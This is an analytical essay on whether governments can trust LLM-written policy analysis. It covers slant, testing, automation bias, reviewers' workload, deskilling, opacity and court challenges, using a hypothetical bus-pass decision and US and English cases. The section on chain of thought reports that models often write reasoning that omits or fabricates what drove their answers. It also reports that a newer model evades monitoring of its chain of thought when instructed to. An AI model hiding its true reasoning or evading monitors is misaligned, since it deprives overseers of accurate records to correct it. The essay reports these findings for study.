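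Supporters can cite the surveys in which Americans of both parties saw a left-leaning slant. They can argue that voters never chose that slant, that a government is entitled to set standards for the tools it buys, and that the disclosure rule would help critics of any party. Opponents object that the order requires neutrality but takes a side by naming only one ideology as a dogma. Even without being told to, a company that wants federal contracts may also avoid accurate findings that the administration dislikes, such as evidence of racial discrimination in housing.

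Critics have the same worry about owners, and their main example is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In the month of the order, Grok praised Hitler in public posts after xAI changed its instructions, and users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI apologised for the posts. In September 2025 the federal procurement agency nevertheless agreed to offer Grok to government departments. Public Citizen and other groups asked the White House budget office to keep it out, partly because they said it failed the order's neutrality test.

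Grok 4's score of 96 per cent on Anthropic's paired prompts does not settle that dispute. A test of one version is weak evidence of how the model would behave after changes its owner might make, or on subjects the test left out. If a government relied on a single supplier, any change in the model's slant would reach every department at once, whereas human advisers differ among themselves.

### Evidence for a particular use

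The region would have to test a model on briefings about youth employment to find out whether it is good enough for that work, because general scores don't measure this. The tests would need a separate check for each kind of failure.

Officials could look for false statements by having the model write briefings on past questions and checking a random sample of 300 factual claims against the sources. If they found no errors, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such claims were false. That limit might be acceptable for a first draft but too high for a document that an assembly member will quote in a debate.

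Checking the claims in a model's analysis cannot reveal which studies it left out, so a librarian would have to search for studies without seeing the model's list. Suppose the model finds 40 relevant studies, the librarian finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The model has found 80 per cent of the librarian's studies. If the two searches are independent, it has also found about 80 per cent of all relevant studies, which means about 50 exist (40 × 30 / 24). The two searches found 46 between them, so both missed about four. The true number could be larger if both tended to miss the same kind of study, such as those in other languages.

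To test for slant, officials could repeat each prompt with a different minister, party or source while keeping the evidence the same. If the model's account of the evidence varies more across these versions than it does when an identical prompt is repeated, the model is adapting to those changes. Staff from each party could also rate the briefings without knowing which prompt produced them, and mark missing arguments as well as unfair wording. The region should decide in advance how much difference it will tolerate, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

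## Whether officials check what the machine tells them

Even a model that does well in such tests will make some mistakes, and governments rely mainly on officials to catch them. DOGE's documents say that people make every decision, the US Department of Transportation plans to have staff review Gemini's drafts, and official guidance in Britain and Germany calls for human control or oversight. AlgorithmWatch complains that such guidance tells officials to review a model's output without saying what a review involves. An official who skims a briefing and approves it has therefore technically followed the guidance.

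### What a review requires

If an LLM writes the briefing on the bus pass, the official who has to check it before it reaches the minister needs time to open the studies it cites and enough skill to see when the briefing presents a survey as a trial. She also needs information that did not come from the model, such as her own search for studies. She must have the authority to reject the briefing, and rejecting it must be no harder for her than approving it. HUD's procedure failed the last condition because overruling the tool took more work than agreeing with it.

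Even with all this, she may trust the briefing too much. Such automation bias leads to what *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. The official makes an error of commission if she repeats the briefing's false claim about a trial, and an error of omission if she overlooks a study because the briefing left it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes such errors to people missing signs that something is wrong or thinking the system's judgement is better than their own. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the design of the software and whether people have to answer for the result. LLMs may make it worse because they explain their advice fluently, which makes the advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

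### Experiments with public officials

The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) distinguished automation bias from "selective adherence", or following advice when it fits one's prejudices. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of how well the teachers would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

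The first experiment had 605 participants and the second had 904. The third had 1,345, all of them civil servants. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in any of the three. This suggests that they don't place special trust in algorithms, but the result would be the same if they trusted both algorithms and experts too much.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade with time.

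Dutch police officers were selective in a different way. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and adding explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these can correct a faulty recommendation, but they are unlikely to change their minds when the recommendation is sound and their intuition is wrong.

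Selective adherence may be the more serious problem in policy work, because ministers usually have a view before they read the briefing. A minister who likes the bus pass will probably question a briefing that opposes it and accept one that supports it. If the model also adapts its account of the evidence to the reader's party, as in one of AlgorithmWatch's tests, each minister will tend to receive the briefing she is least likely to check. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA* (behavioural public administration) lists both biases as risks for civil servants who use AI and calls for more research on them.

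### Too much trust in language models, and too little

In recent experiments with LLMs, people made both mistakes. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a 2026 study in which people answered hard questions with help from a model that was usually wrong. The researchers chose a weak model so that sensible reliance on a good tool could not explain the results. Without AI, participants answered 27 per cent of questions correctly and admitted ignorance on 44 per cent. With AI, the figures fell to 9 and 3 per cent. Paying participants for accuracy raised the figures only to 16 and 8 per cent. In another experiment, at the Wharton business school, people accepted wrong AI answers 80 per cent of the time and were more confident than those working alone. Neither experiment tested officials checking work in their own field, and the first used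 a model that was usually wrong, which is a worst case.

An experiment with caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles comes closer to public administration. The caseworkers answered difficult multiple-choice questions of the kind they might get at work. Those without a chatbot got 49 per cent right. Others saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53 to 100 per cent. The best chatbots, which were right at least 96 per cent of the time, improved the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, to about 76 per cent. If the caseworkers had copied every suggestion from these chatbots, they would have scored at least 96 per cent.

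They had no way of knowing that the chatbot was so good, so their caution was understandable. But it means that human review can make a result worse. Suppose a report contains 300 claims, of which 15 are false. If the reviewer corrects a share c of the false claims and wrongly changes a share s of the true ones, then:

change in the number of correct claims = 15c − 285s

A reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of the false claims and spoils 3 per cent of the true ones fixes 6 errors and adds between 8 and 9. Deleting a true claim may do less harm than leaving in a false one, but a government that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will overestimate how much they help.

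Researchers have looked for ways to help people tell good advice from bad. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice also reduces over-reliance. Before she opens the briefing, the official could write down which studies she expects to matter and what they found.

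Such measures can also go too far. Jessica Bo and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on 400 people doing logic and estimation tasks, including a standing disclaimer and highlights on words where the model's confidence was low. The measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not help people rely on the advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong.

### The cost of checking every claim

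The official has the same report of 300 claims, 15 of them false, and has time to check 30 chosen at random. On average she will find 1.5 of the false claims and miss 13.5. There is about a 20 per cent chance that she will find none and pass the report as clean.

A spot check can still help her estimate the report's error rate. If she finds two false claims among the 30, her best estimate is about 7 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 22 per cent. Two errors might be reason enough to send the whole report back. Correcting those two and publishing the rest would be a mistake, because she has no reason to think the other 270 claims are any more accurate.

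Removing all the errors requires checking nearly everything. Even if she checks 285 of the 300 claims, she has less than an even chance of having found all 15 false ones. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, advise policymakers to treat a model's output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources. Suppose the draft saved 40 hours of writing and each check takes 10 minutes:

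| Check | Time spent | False claims left, on average | Time saved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 15 | 40 hours |
| 30 random claims | 5 hours | 13.5 | 35 hours |
| All 300 claims | 50 hours | 0 | −10 hours |

The table assumes that she recognises every false claim she checks. If each check takes eight minutes, checking all 300 claims uses up the 40 hours she saved. If the software links each claim to the exact passage that supports it, a check might take three minutes, and she would still save 25 hours. If she has to find and read each paper, checking will take more time than the draft saved.

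The comparison slightly understates the time the machine saves, because a careful department would also check a human draft for mistakes. If the region would have spent 20 hours checking its own analyst's work, fully checking the machine's draft takes only 30 hours more, and the region still saves 10 hours overall. But an analyst who has read the studies has already done much of the checking by the time she finishes writing.

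Most departments will compromise. The official might check the 40 claims the recommendation depends on, which would take under seven hours, and a random sample of the rest. This is a sensible use of her time, as long as the minister knows which claims nobody has checked. She would still need to search separately for missing studies.

### Drafting with an opinionated model

Reviewers can catch a slant in what an AI writes only if they have not absorbed it themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant can shift its users' opinions. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side. Independent judges found that these participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and the participants'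 answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way.

The assistant used a version of GPT-3, which is now very old. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people writing about contested social issues. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove its effect on their attitudes.

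These were members of the public writing briefly on subjects they may have thought little about. An official with ten years in transport policy should be harder to sway, although she may also draft with the model every day. Some politicians use chatbots even earlier. Wildberger, the German digital minister, structures his thoughts with a chatbot and asks it for two or three more ideas, usually repeating this four or five times. By the end he would find it hard to say which ideas were his. AlgorithmWatch also warns that if many officials put similar questions to chatbots, they may receive similar answers and mistake them for a consensus. For example, an official who asked a colleague for a second opinion on the bus pass could get the chatbot's answer again.

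### Deskilling

People who stop doing a task can lose the ability to do it unaided, a process called deskilling. Fourie and colleagues warn that policymakers' analytical and drafting skills may weaken this way, and want institutions to be able to keep working without the model. They offer no measurements, and the best evidence comes from other professions.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

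New staff may never acquire the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran an experiment for Anthropic (2026) in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test about the library, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Among those with the assistant, developers who asked it for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. *Trusting the Tool* cites a similar finding about office work: people with fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least.

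Nobody can infer from these figures how fast a ministry would lose its skills, because analysing a policy differs from spotting a growth on a screen. But junior analysts learn to judge studies largely by reading them and writing first drafts. If the region gives that work to an LLM, its current staff may check the drafts well for years, but their replacements will have less experience of the work they check. The region may not notice this until it needs to overrule the model on something important.

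### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

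Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the checking the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. A government that would hesitate to let an unreliable system decide alone may use it if a person must approve each result. If the system then causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that person. Green often discusses overseers' working conditions. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his point that they "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

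He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that the human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if the justification was approved. For the bus pass, the regional government would have to show the assembly that its officials can find errors in machine-written briefings before it started using them.

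Green's first claim is too pessimistic if it means that people can never do this. A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used an algorithm to score the risk to children whom callers reported, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval to override the system. The staff had other information, including what the caller had told them. An official is in a similar position if they have read the main studies on free fares, but not if they have seen only the briefing.

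This finding is compatible with Green's remedy, which allows human oversight where an agency can show that it works, but it weakens the case for treating human review as a formality everywhere. The people who approve the agency's justification also need time, skill and independent information. Without these, assembly members could approve the region's evidence unchecked as easily as an official approves a briefing, and their vote would give the system more legitimacy than her signature did.

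The region could at least test how well its own officials catch errors. It could plant 20 false claims in briefings that officials check under their usual deadlines, and remove any they miss before the briefings reach the minister. If officials caught only six, the assembly would know that human review at current staffing misses most errors of that kind. It could then pay for more review time, restrict the model to work that is easier to check, or stop using it for briefings.

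## Whether an opaque analysis can be explained and challenged in court

People outside government may also need to check a machine's analysis. Suppose the region relies on such an analysis to choose the wage subsidy over the bus pass, and a youth charity thinks the analysis is wrong. The charity has to find out how the region reached its conclusion, show what is wrong with it, and get the region to decide again, if necessary by going to court. If the analysis is opaque, the charity may be unable to take the first of these steps.

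### Secrecy, lack of expertise and scale

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity. A company or government may keep its method secret. The people affected may lack the training to follow the method even when they can see it. Or the method may be hard for anyone to follow because of how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates. Burrell was writing about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, but the distinctions also apply to policy analysis.

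| Source of opacity | Example | What disclosure achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A contractor refuses to release its forecasting spreadsheet | Removes the problem |
| Lack of expertise | The region publishes the spreadsheet, but nobody at the charity can read it | Helps only if the charity finds an expert or the region explains the method plainly |
| Scale | An LLM with billions of parameters recommends the subsidy | Lets outsiders test the model, but does not tell them why it gave that answer |

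If a supplier published all of an LLM's parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, researchers could run the model themselves, change the prompt and see whether the recommendation changed. They could not do that with a secret model, so disclosure is useful. But billions of parameters would not explain why the model recommended one policy over another. Commercial LLMs are usually both secret and very large, and a government that promises transparency may address only the secrecy.

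### Explaining the output and justifying the policy

Someone explaining the LLM's output would have to show how the prompt, the documents and the parameters produced the word "subsidy". The minister has to justify the policy, which means showing why the region should prefer the subsidy. She might cite evidence that it would create more jobs than the pass, and give her reason for counting every job equally. She could have excellent reasons for a policy even if nobody could explain how the idea arose. Tracing every step behind a recommendation, which engineers could in principle do, wouldn't show that the recommendation was good.

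On one view, it therefore doesn't matter whether the idea for the subsidy came from an opaque model or a human adviser, as long as the minister can support it with evidence and arguments that anyone can examine. American courts already treat human officials in a similar way. They hesitate to probe officials' minds and instead examine the process an agency used to reach its decision, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy research group.

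The objection is that reasons written after a decision may hide what determined it. Suppose the LLM chose the subsidy over the pass because the prompt listed the subsidy first, and the official then asked it for a written justification. The memo would discuss jobs and costs, and every sentence might be true. But if the official had listed the pass first, she might have received an equally persuasive memo for the pass. American agencies also may not rely on factors Congress did not intend them to consider, and a court could not tell from the memo whether such a factor had affected the output.

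Written reasons have also become weaker evidence that anyone thought about the problem. A careful explanation used to take an agency a lot of work. But as *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) points out, an LLM can write one in seconds and tends to sound confident whether or not it is right.

The view that independent reasons are enough works well when people can check those reasons without the model. If an LLM finds a wrong cross-reference in a regulation, an official can look it up, and nobody needs to know how the LLM found it. But when the model's output is part of the evidence, the government has to explain how the model produced it. If the region expects 2,000 jobs only because a model forecast them, its justification is no better than the forecast.

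### Why a model's stated reasoning is not a reliable record

Many LLMs write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers have found that this text often omits things that changed the model's answer, so it may be a poor explanation for the region to file.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. One kind suggested an answer that the user supposedly favoured. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Across the models, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. For hints about the user's preference, it averaged 53.9 per cent. This matters when an official's prompt reveals what the minister wants.

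In a keyword search, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A department that kept only the answers would therefore lose most of these warnings. All these rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Exam questions with planted hints also differ from policy briefings, so the percentages may not be the same in government.

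Anthropic researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of comparing its answers. They found cases in which the model had been given an answer and produced plausible reasoning to support it, while its actual computation was different. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which summarises this work, notes that the fabrication was visible in the trace but not in the text the model wrote.

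*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a chain of thought tends to be more accurate when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer. A long cost calculation may therefore leave a more accurate record than a simple choice between two schemes. But the paper also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after their answer has settled, so much of the chain of thought may have no effect on the result.

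Newer models may not produce a better record. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears there and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it does not show that Astra would mislead an official who asked about bus passes. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that developers need auditing methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

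A chain of thought can still help someone challenge a decision. If it mentions the minister's preference, the charity has a good reason to ask whether that preference affected the recommendation. But the preference may have affected the recommendation even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

### American law and the truck drivers' hours

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default rules for how federal agencies make regulations, and people affected by a regulation can challenge it in court. Courts have drawn three duties from the act that bear on machine analysis:

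- An agency must give notice of the technical studies and data behind a proposed rule early enough for people to comment. It must expose the "most critical factual material" to refutation.
- It must make a reasoned decision, with a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. A court will set aside a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.
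- When it uses a computer model, it must explain the model's assumptions and method, and defend them fully if someone challenges them.

*Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007) shows how these duties work. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was reviewing a 2005 rule that let truck drivers drive for 11 hours a day, where the limit had been 10 for decades. The rule also let them restart their weekly count of hours after 34 hours off duty, which could add 17 hours to a seven-day week. The agency justified both provisions with a cost-benefit analysis that depended on a model of fatigue and crashes.

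The agency had commissioned a study based on records of more than 50,000 truck accidents. Among fatal crashes in the 10th hour of driving, 4.4 per cent involved a tired driver. The figure was 9.6 per cent for the 11th hour and 25 per cent for all crashes in the 13th hour or later. Instead of using these figures directly, the agency drew a smooth curve through them and placed the 25 per cent at hour 17. Moving such a high point four hours to the right let the curve climb more gently, so it passed well below the study's figure for the 11th hour. The agency then calculated:

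multiplier for hour h = risk on the curve at hour h / average risk for hours 1 to 11

In the study, the risk more than doubled between the 10th and 11th hours, but in the agency's model it rose by only 30 per cent. Dividing both risks by the same average cannot change their ratio, so the difference must come from the curve. Public Citizen, which now opposes AI in rulemaking, was one of the challengers. It also objected to the division, because the average included the dangerous 11th hour.

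The agency had published this method only with the final rule, too late for anyone to comment. It had also never explained why it chose hour 17. Its lawyer told the court that drivers who crashed after the 12th hour had been driving for about 17 hours on average. That might have been a sensible reason, but the court would not uphold the rule based on an explanation that a lawyer supplied afterwards.

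Public Citizen also had to show that the late disclosure had harmed it. It did so by presenting the argument it would have made to the agency, that with the point at hour 13, the curve would have passed close to the study's own figure for the 11th hour. The court struck down both provisions. It also found that the agency had not explained why its model left out the fatigue that builds up over a longer working week.

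The court required the agency to explain its statistical method but expressed no view on whether the method was valid. The D.C. Circuit (2013) later described the decision as resting on "two technical shortcomings". An agency that loses in this way can publish its method, invite comments and try again. The 2005 rule was itself nearly identical to one the same court had struck down the year before.

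Public Citizen could find the choice of hour 17, question it and redraw the curve. If an LLM had instead estimated the risks directly from the accident reports, its parameters might have contained an equally important choice that neither the agency nor its critics could find. A strict court might rule that the agency could not rely on an estimate whose assumptions it could not explain. A more lenient court might accept tests showing that the LLM's estimates were usually accurate.

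### Whether a person has to do the reasoning

*Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* argues that courts could plausibly read the Administrative Procedure Act as requiring substantive human involvement, so agencies may have to do more than explain the tool. Ascher and Lewis, who wrote the paper, are lawyers at Governing for Impact, an American organisation that works on regulatory law.

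Ascher and Lewis start from an agency's duty to explain its models. An agency that uses an LLM would have to say how it chose the model, what prompts it used, how it checked the results and why it considers them reliable. The APA also requires agencies to consider the material that people submit, and Ascher and Lewis infer that an agency must reach its reasons through actual deliberation. DOGE's plan allowed a person 12 minutes to review a deregulatory proposal written by AI. Ascher and Lewis argue that an official who simply approved the output would have abandoned the duty to deliberate, and a court might find the agency's stated reason "contrived".

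Their argument also applies to public comments. The D.C. Circuit has said that an agency may breach its duty to consider comments by relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries, and an LLM's summary could be skewed too. Officials also must not have an "unalterably closed mind", a demanding standard under which, as far as Ascher and Lewis know, no court has ever disqualified an official. But the wording of a prompt might prevent a model from ever accepting an objection, whereas even an opinionated official can be persuaded. If officials told an LLM to rebut every comment on the bus pass, it would probably rebut the bus company's letter about its contract, even if the letter was right.

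Another contributor to Notice & Comment, the administrative law blog that published their article, writes that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) reflects a "traditionally human idea of reason". That supports their argument, but Congress passed the APA in 1946, when it could hardly have had any other idea of reason.

One reply is that agency heads have long signed rules that their staff wrote. If the published reasons are sound and answer the important comments, a court that is reluctant to examine an official's thinking may have little basis for asking who wrote the first draft. Using AI might also lead to more deliberation. According to Notice & Comment, the usual argument for it is that automating menial work gives officials more time for the substance of rules. DOGE's former general counsel expects agencies will still need lawyers and policy experts for substantial work after using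 every available tool. Ascher and Lewis accept that such human involvement would change their analysis, and they describe the pure rubber stamp partly as a way to work out the principles.

Their argument is well supported where an agency uses an LLM's output as evidence, because courts already require agencies to explain their models. The argument that a court should strike down a well-reasoned rule because no person did the reasoning is newer. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, calls such arguments reasonable but "untested".

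Before anyone can make these arguments in court, they have to know that the agency used AI. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, thinks existing duties arguably require agencies to disclose it, but concedes they may not cover every use. Governing for Impact submitted questions about AI as a formal comment on a proposed rule from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency. Ascher thinks agencies probably have to give a reasoned response to such a comment, even if the response is a refusal.

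### The right to run the model in England

An English case on drug appraisal concerned access to a working model, which goes further than publication of a method. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on treatments, had limited a class of Alzheimer's drugs to patients with moderately severe disease. Eisai, which held the UK licence for one of the drugs, wanted to test the economic model behind the guidance, but NICE gave it a read-only copy. Casemine's *Eisai Ltd, R (on the application of) v. National Institute for Health*, a summary of the 2008 judgment, explains that Eisai could see the formulas and data but could not change an assumption to see its effect on the result.

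In the comparison of the wage subsidy and the bus pass, the charity could see from a read-only spreadsheet that the region had counted every job equally. If it could also run the spreadsheet, it could count each job for the poorest fifth three times and find that the pass came out ahead. It could do this with a calculator for only two schemes, but nobody can recalculate thousands of linked cells by hand.

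NICE argued that checking the model was its own job, that it owed confidentiality to the university that had built the model, and that releasing a working version would delay its appraisals by two or three months. The Court of Appeal rejected all three arguments because the model was central to the decision and companies could not respond intelligently without testing its reliability themselves. The court said judges should be "very slow" to let administrative difficulties prevent a model's release where fairness requires it, according to LAG's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, a digest from a legal publisher.

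NICE had to give Eisai the working model, hear its comments and make a fresh decision, but the existing guidance stayed in force and Eisai did not win wider use of its drug. The case probably mattered more for later appraisals. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that NICE failed to get permission to appeal to the country's highest court and accepted that it must release working models on request.

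### A working copy of a language model

A region that uses a commercial LLM cannot disclose the model, as the court told NICE to do, because it runs on the supplier's computers and the region has no copy. NICE has faced a milder version of this problem. The judgment in the National Archives' *Servier Laboratories Ltd, R (on the application of) v National Institute* records that when the drug company Servier sued over another undisclosed model, NICE said it would have liked to release the model but had promised to keep it confidential.

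The closest equivalent to a working copy would be whatever the charity needs to repeat and vary the analysis. The region would release the prompt, the documents, the settings, the exact model version and every answer its officials received. It would also have to arrange for the charity to use the same version during the consultation. The charity could then reverse the order of the two schemes, or tell the model to give more weight to jobs for the poorest.

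Every answer matters because an LLM can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose the charity runs the region's prompt 100 times, and the model recommends the subsidy 60 times and the pass 40 times. The single answer in the region's file is then much less persuasive. If those proportions are typical, an official who wanted the subsidy could ask three times and have a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.4³) of getting at least one answer recommending it. If the model recommended the subsidy all 100 times, the charity would know that the answer was stable, but it might still be wrong because the model might have counted every job equally each time.

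Changes of version are harder to deal with. A court might hear the case a year after the decision, when the supplier has withdrawn the model. The charity would still have the old prompts and answers, but could not run new tests. The region could write continued access into its contract, or use a model that it is allowed to store. Even then, the charity could only change the prompts and compare the answers. It could not directly change an assumption inside the LLM, such as the value of a poor person's job, as an analyst could with each assumption in the economic model in Eisai's case.

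The region could avoid much of this difficulty by having the LLM write a conventional spreadsheet or program to produce the forecast. Young describes a research method called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into computer code and the code calculates the answer, so the code is a true record of the calculation. A dubious choice like hour 17 would still need a justification, but the charity could find it and change it. Young notes that the method does not work for open-ended reasoning that can't be translated into code. It would suit a forecast of bus pass costs much better than a judgement about what twenty conflicting studies show.

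*Eisai* suggests that English judges would be unlikely to accept confidentiality or extra work as a region's reason for withholding a model. But NICE had a working model to hand over, and the region does not, so ordering it to release one would be of no use. A court might still decide that the region should not have based a central finding on a model it does not have.

### Warnings and lawsuits so far

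In August 2026 former American officials warned that courts may overturn government actions taken with the help of AI, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted by SEJ. Agencies must show reasoned decision-making, but Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, told Bloomberg that it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Lauren McFerran, of the technology institute of the American union federation AFL-CIO, told Government Executive that relying too heavily on AI to cut regulations could lead to more scrutiny from judges instead of more repeals.

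These are predictions, and the lawyers and officials making them have not yet cited a ruling on a regulation written by an LLM. The closest case they cite is the lawsuit over the humanities grants that DOGE staff used ChatGPT to screen in 2025. The public learned about the screening only because of the lawsuit. The staff had asked ChatGPT for answers of fewer than 120 characters, which leaves almost no room for a reason. But cancelling a grant is different from making a regulation, so a ruling in that case would not settle what an agency must disclose when it invites comments on a rule.

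It is also uncertain whether the duty to explain a computer model covers an LLM that drafts text or summarises comments rather than forecasting effects. If it does, courts will have to decide what counts as an explanation. An agency could offer the supplier's documentation or the results of accuracy tests, but it could not give a step-by-step account like the one Public Citizen criticised in detail.

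The requirement to show harm could cause even more trouble, because a challenger must say fairly specifically what it objects to in the undisclosed material and how it would have responded. Public Citizen could do that because the agency eventually published its method. If an agency cannot explain how an LLM reached a figure, the challenger has nothing as specific as hour 17 to object to, and a court would have to decide whether the agency or the challenger should lose as a result.

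## What democratic oversight would require

Few policies reach a court, and a judge who reviews one mainly asks whether the government acted lawfully. So parliaments, auditors and the public have to assess whether the analysis was good enough to act on, preferably before the government spends the money.

If a machine helped to make the case for the bus pass, the regional assembly can be a forum in Bovens's sense only if:

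1. its members know that the government used a machine, and for what;
2. they, or people working for them, can examine the analysis and run it again;
3. a person who understands the analysis answers their questions;
4. their judgement can still change the outcome.

### Disclosure for each policy

When Governing for Impact commented on the federal personnel agency's proposed rule, it asked eleven questions, which Ascher lists. They cover:

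- whether the agency used AI to make the rule, and how;
- which product it used, how it chose and bought the product, whether anyone had trained the product further for a particular purpose, and what kinds of data the product had learned from;
- what prompts staff entered, what outputs they received and what they did with them;
- how staff checked the outputs and met data security and privacy requirements;
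- whether anyone outside the agency developed, modified, supplied or used AI for the rule.

An analyst working on the bus pass could answer most of these questions in an hour or two if she had kept notes. She might not be able to answer the one about training data, because suppliers often keep that data secret. But the assembly would then at least know that the region had relied on a product it knew little about.

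Disclosure depends on officials knowing what their staff did. A department head may honestly answer "no" when asked whether AI was used, because nobody told her that a junior analyst had pasted twelve studies into a chatbot. Where agencies have no standing duty to disclose, someone has to ask and may have to sue. Skerry describes two such lawsuits from October 2025. A student advocacy group sued the US Department of Education to find out how much it had used AI in rulemaking. The Democracy Forward Foundation, a legal organisation, sued four agencies for records about SweetREX and the use of AI in deregulation, and by May 2026 the court had not resolved the case. Agencies usually accept comments on a proposed rule for a month or two, so answers this late cannot help people who want to comment.

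### A record that others can rerun

The region would have to keep the prompts, documents, settings, exact model version and every answer so that others could repeat the analysis. It would need the same records for a challenge in court. Storage costs almost nothing, since a thousand prompts and answers of 1,000 words each take up about 6 megabytes, roughly as much as two phone photos.

The more serious drawback is that disclosure would make officials less candid. A minister is less likely to ask a chatbot for the strongest arguments against her own scheme if her opponents can read the exchange the next day. The region could keep the full record, publish the part that supports its findings, and let a committee read the rest in confidence. But the record would contain only what officials did on official systems. It would be misleading if an analyst tried ten prompts on her own phone and then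 entered the most convenient one at work.

People who did not do the original analysis should then repeat it. The assembly's research office might need two weeks to reverse the order of the options, try a second model and rebuild the forecast. Rerunning the same model repeats any consistent mistake, and a second LLM may share that mistake because developers train their models on much of the same text, so at least one estimate should come from a method that does not use an LLM.

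An audit can test whether a whole department keeps honest records, whereas replication tests only one analysis. Suppose officials failed to declare their use of AI in 30 of 300 briefings. An auditor who picked 30 briefings at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one with undeclared use. To recognise it, the auditor would have to compare each briefing with the department's software logs, which do not cover private phones. Audits usually come after a policy has begun, so they do more to improve the records of later policies than to correct those of the current one.

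### A named official and a reasoned reply

The region should name an official to answer for the analysis. This takes little effort, but the official's signature does not prove that anyone checked the work. One official may also not be enough, because the head of transport analysis can explain why the forecast left out a study, but only the minister can defend how much weight the region gave to jobs for the poorest.

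The region could publish its analysis six weeks before the vote, so that criticism could still change the outcome. Anyone who pointed out a specific error would receive a written reply explaining what the region had changed, or why it had changed nothing. Officials could answer each distinct argument once, in public, however many people made it, though machine-generated objections could still make this a lot of work.

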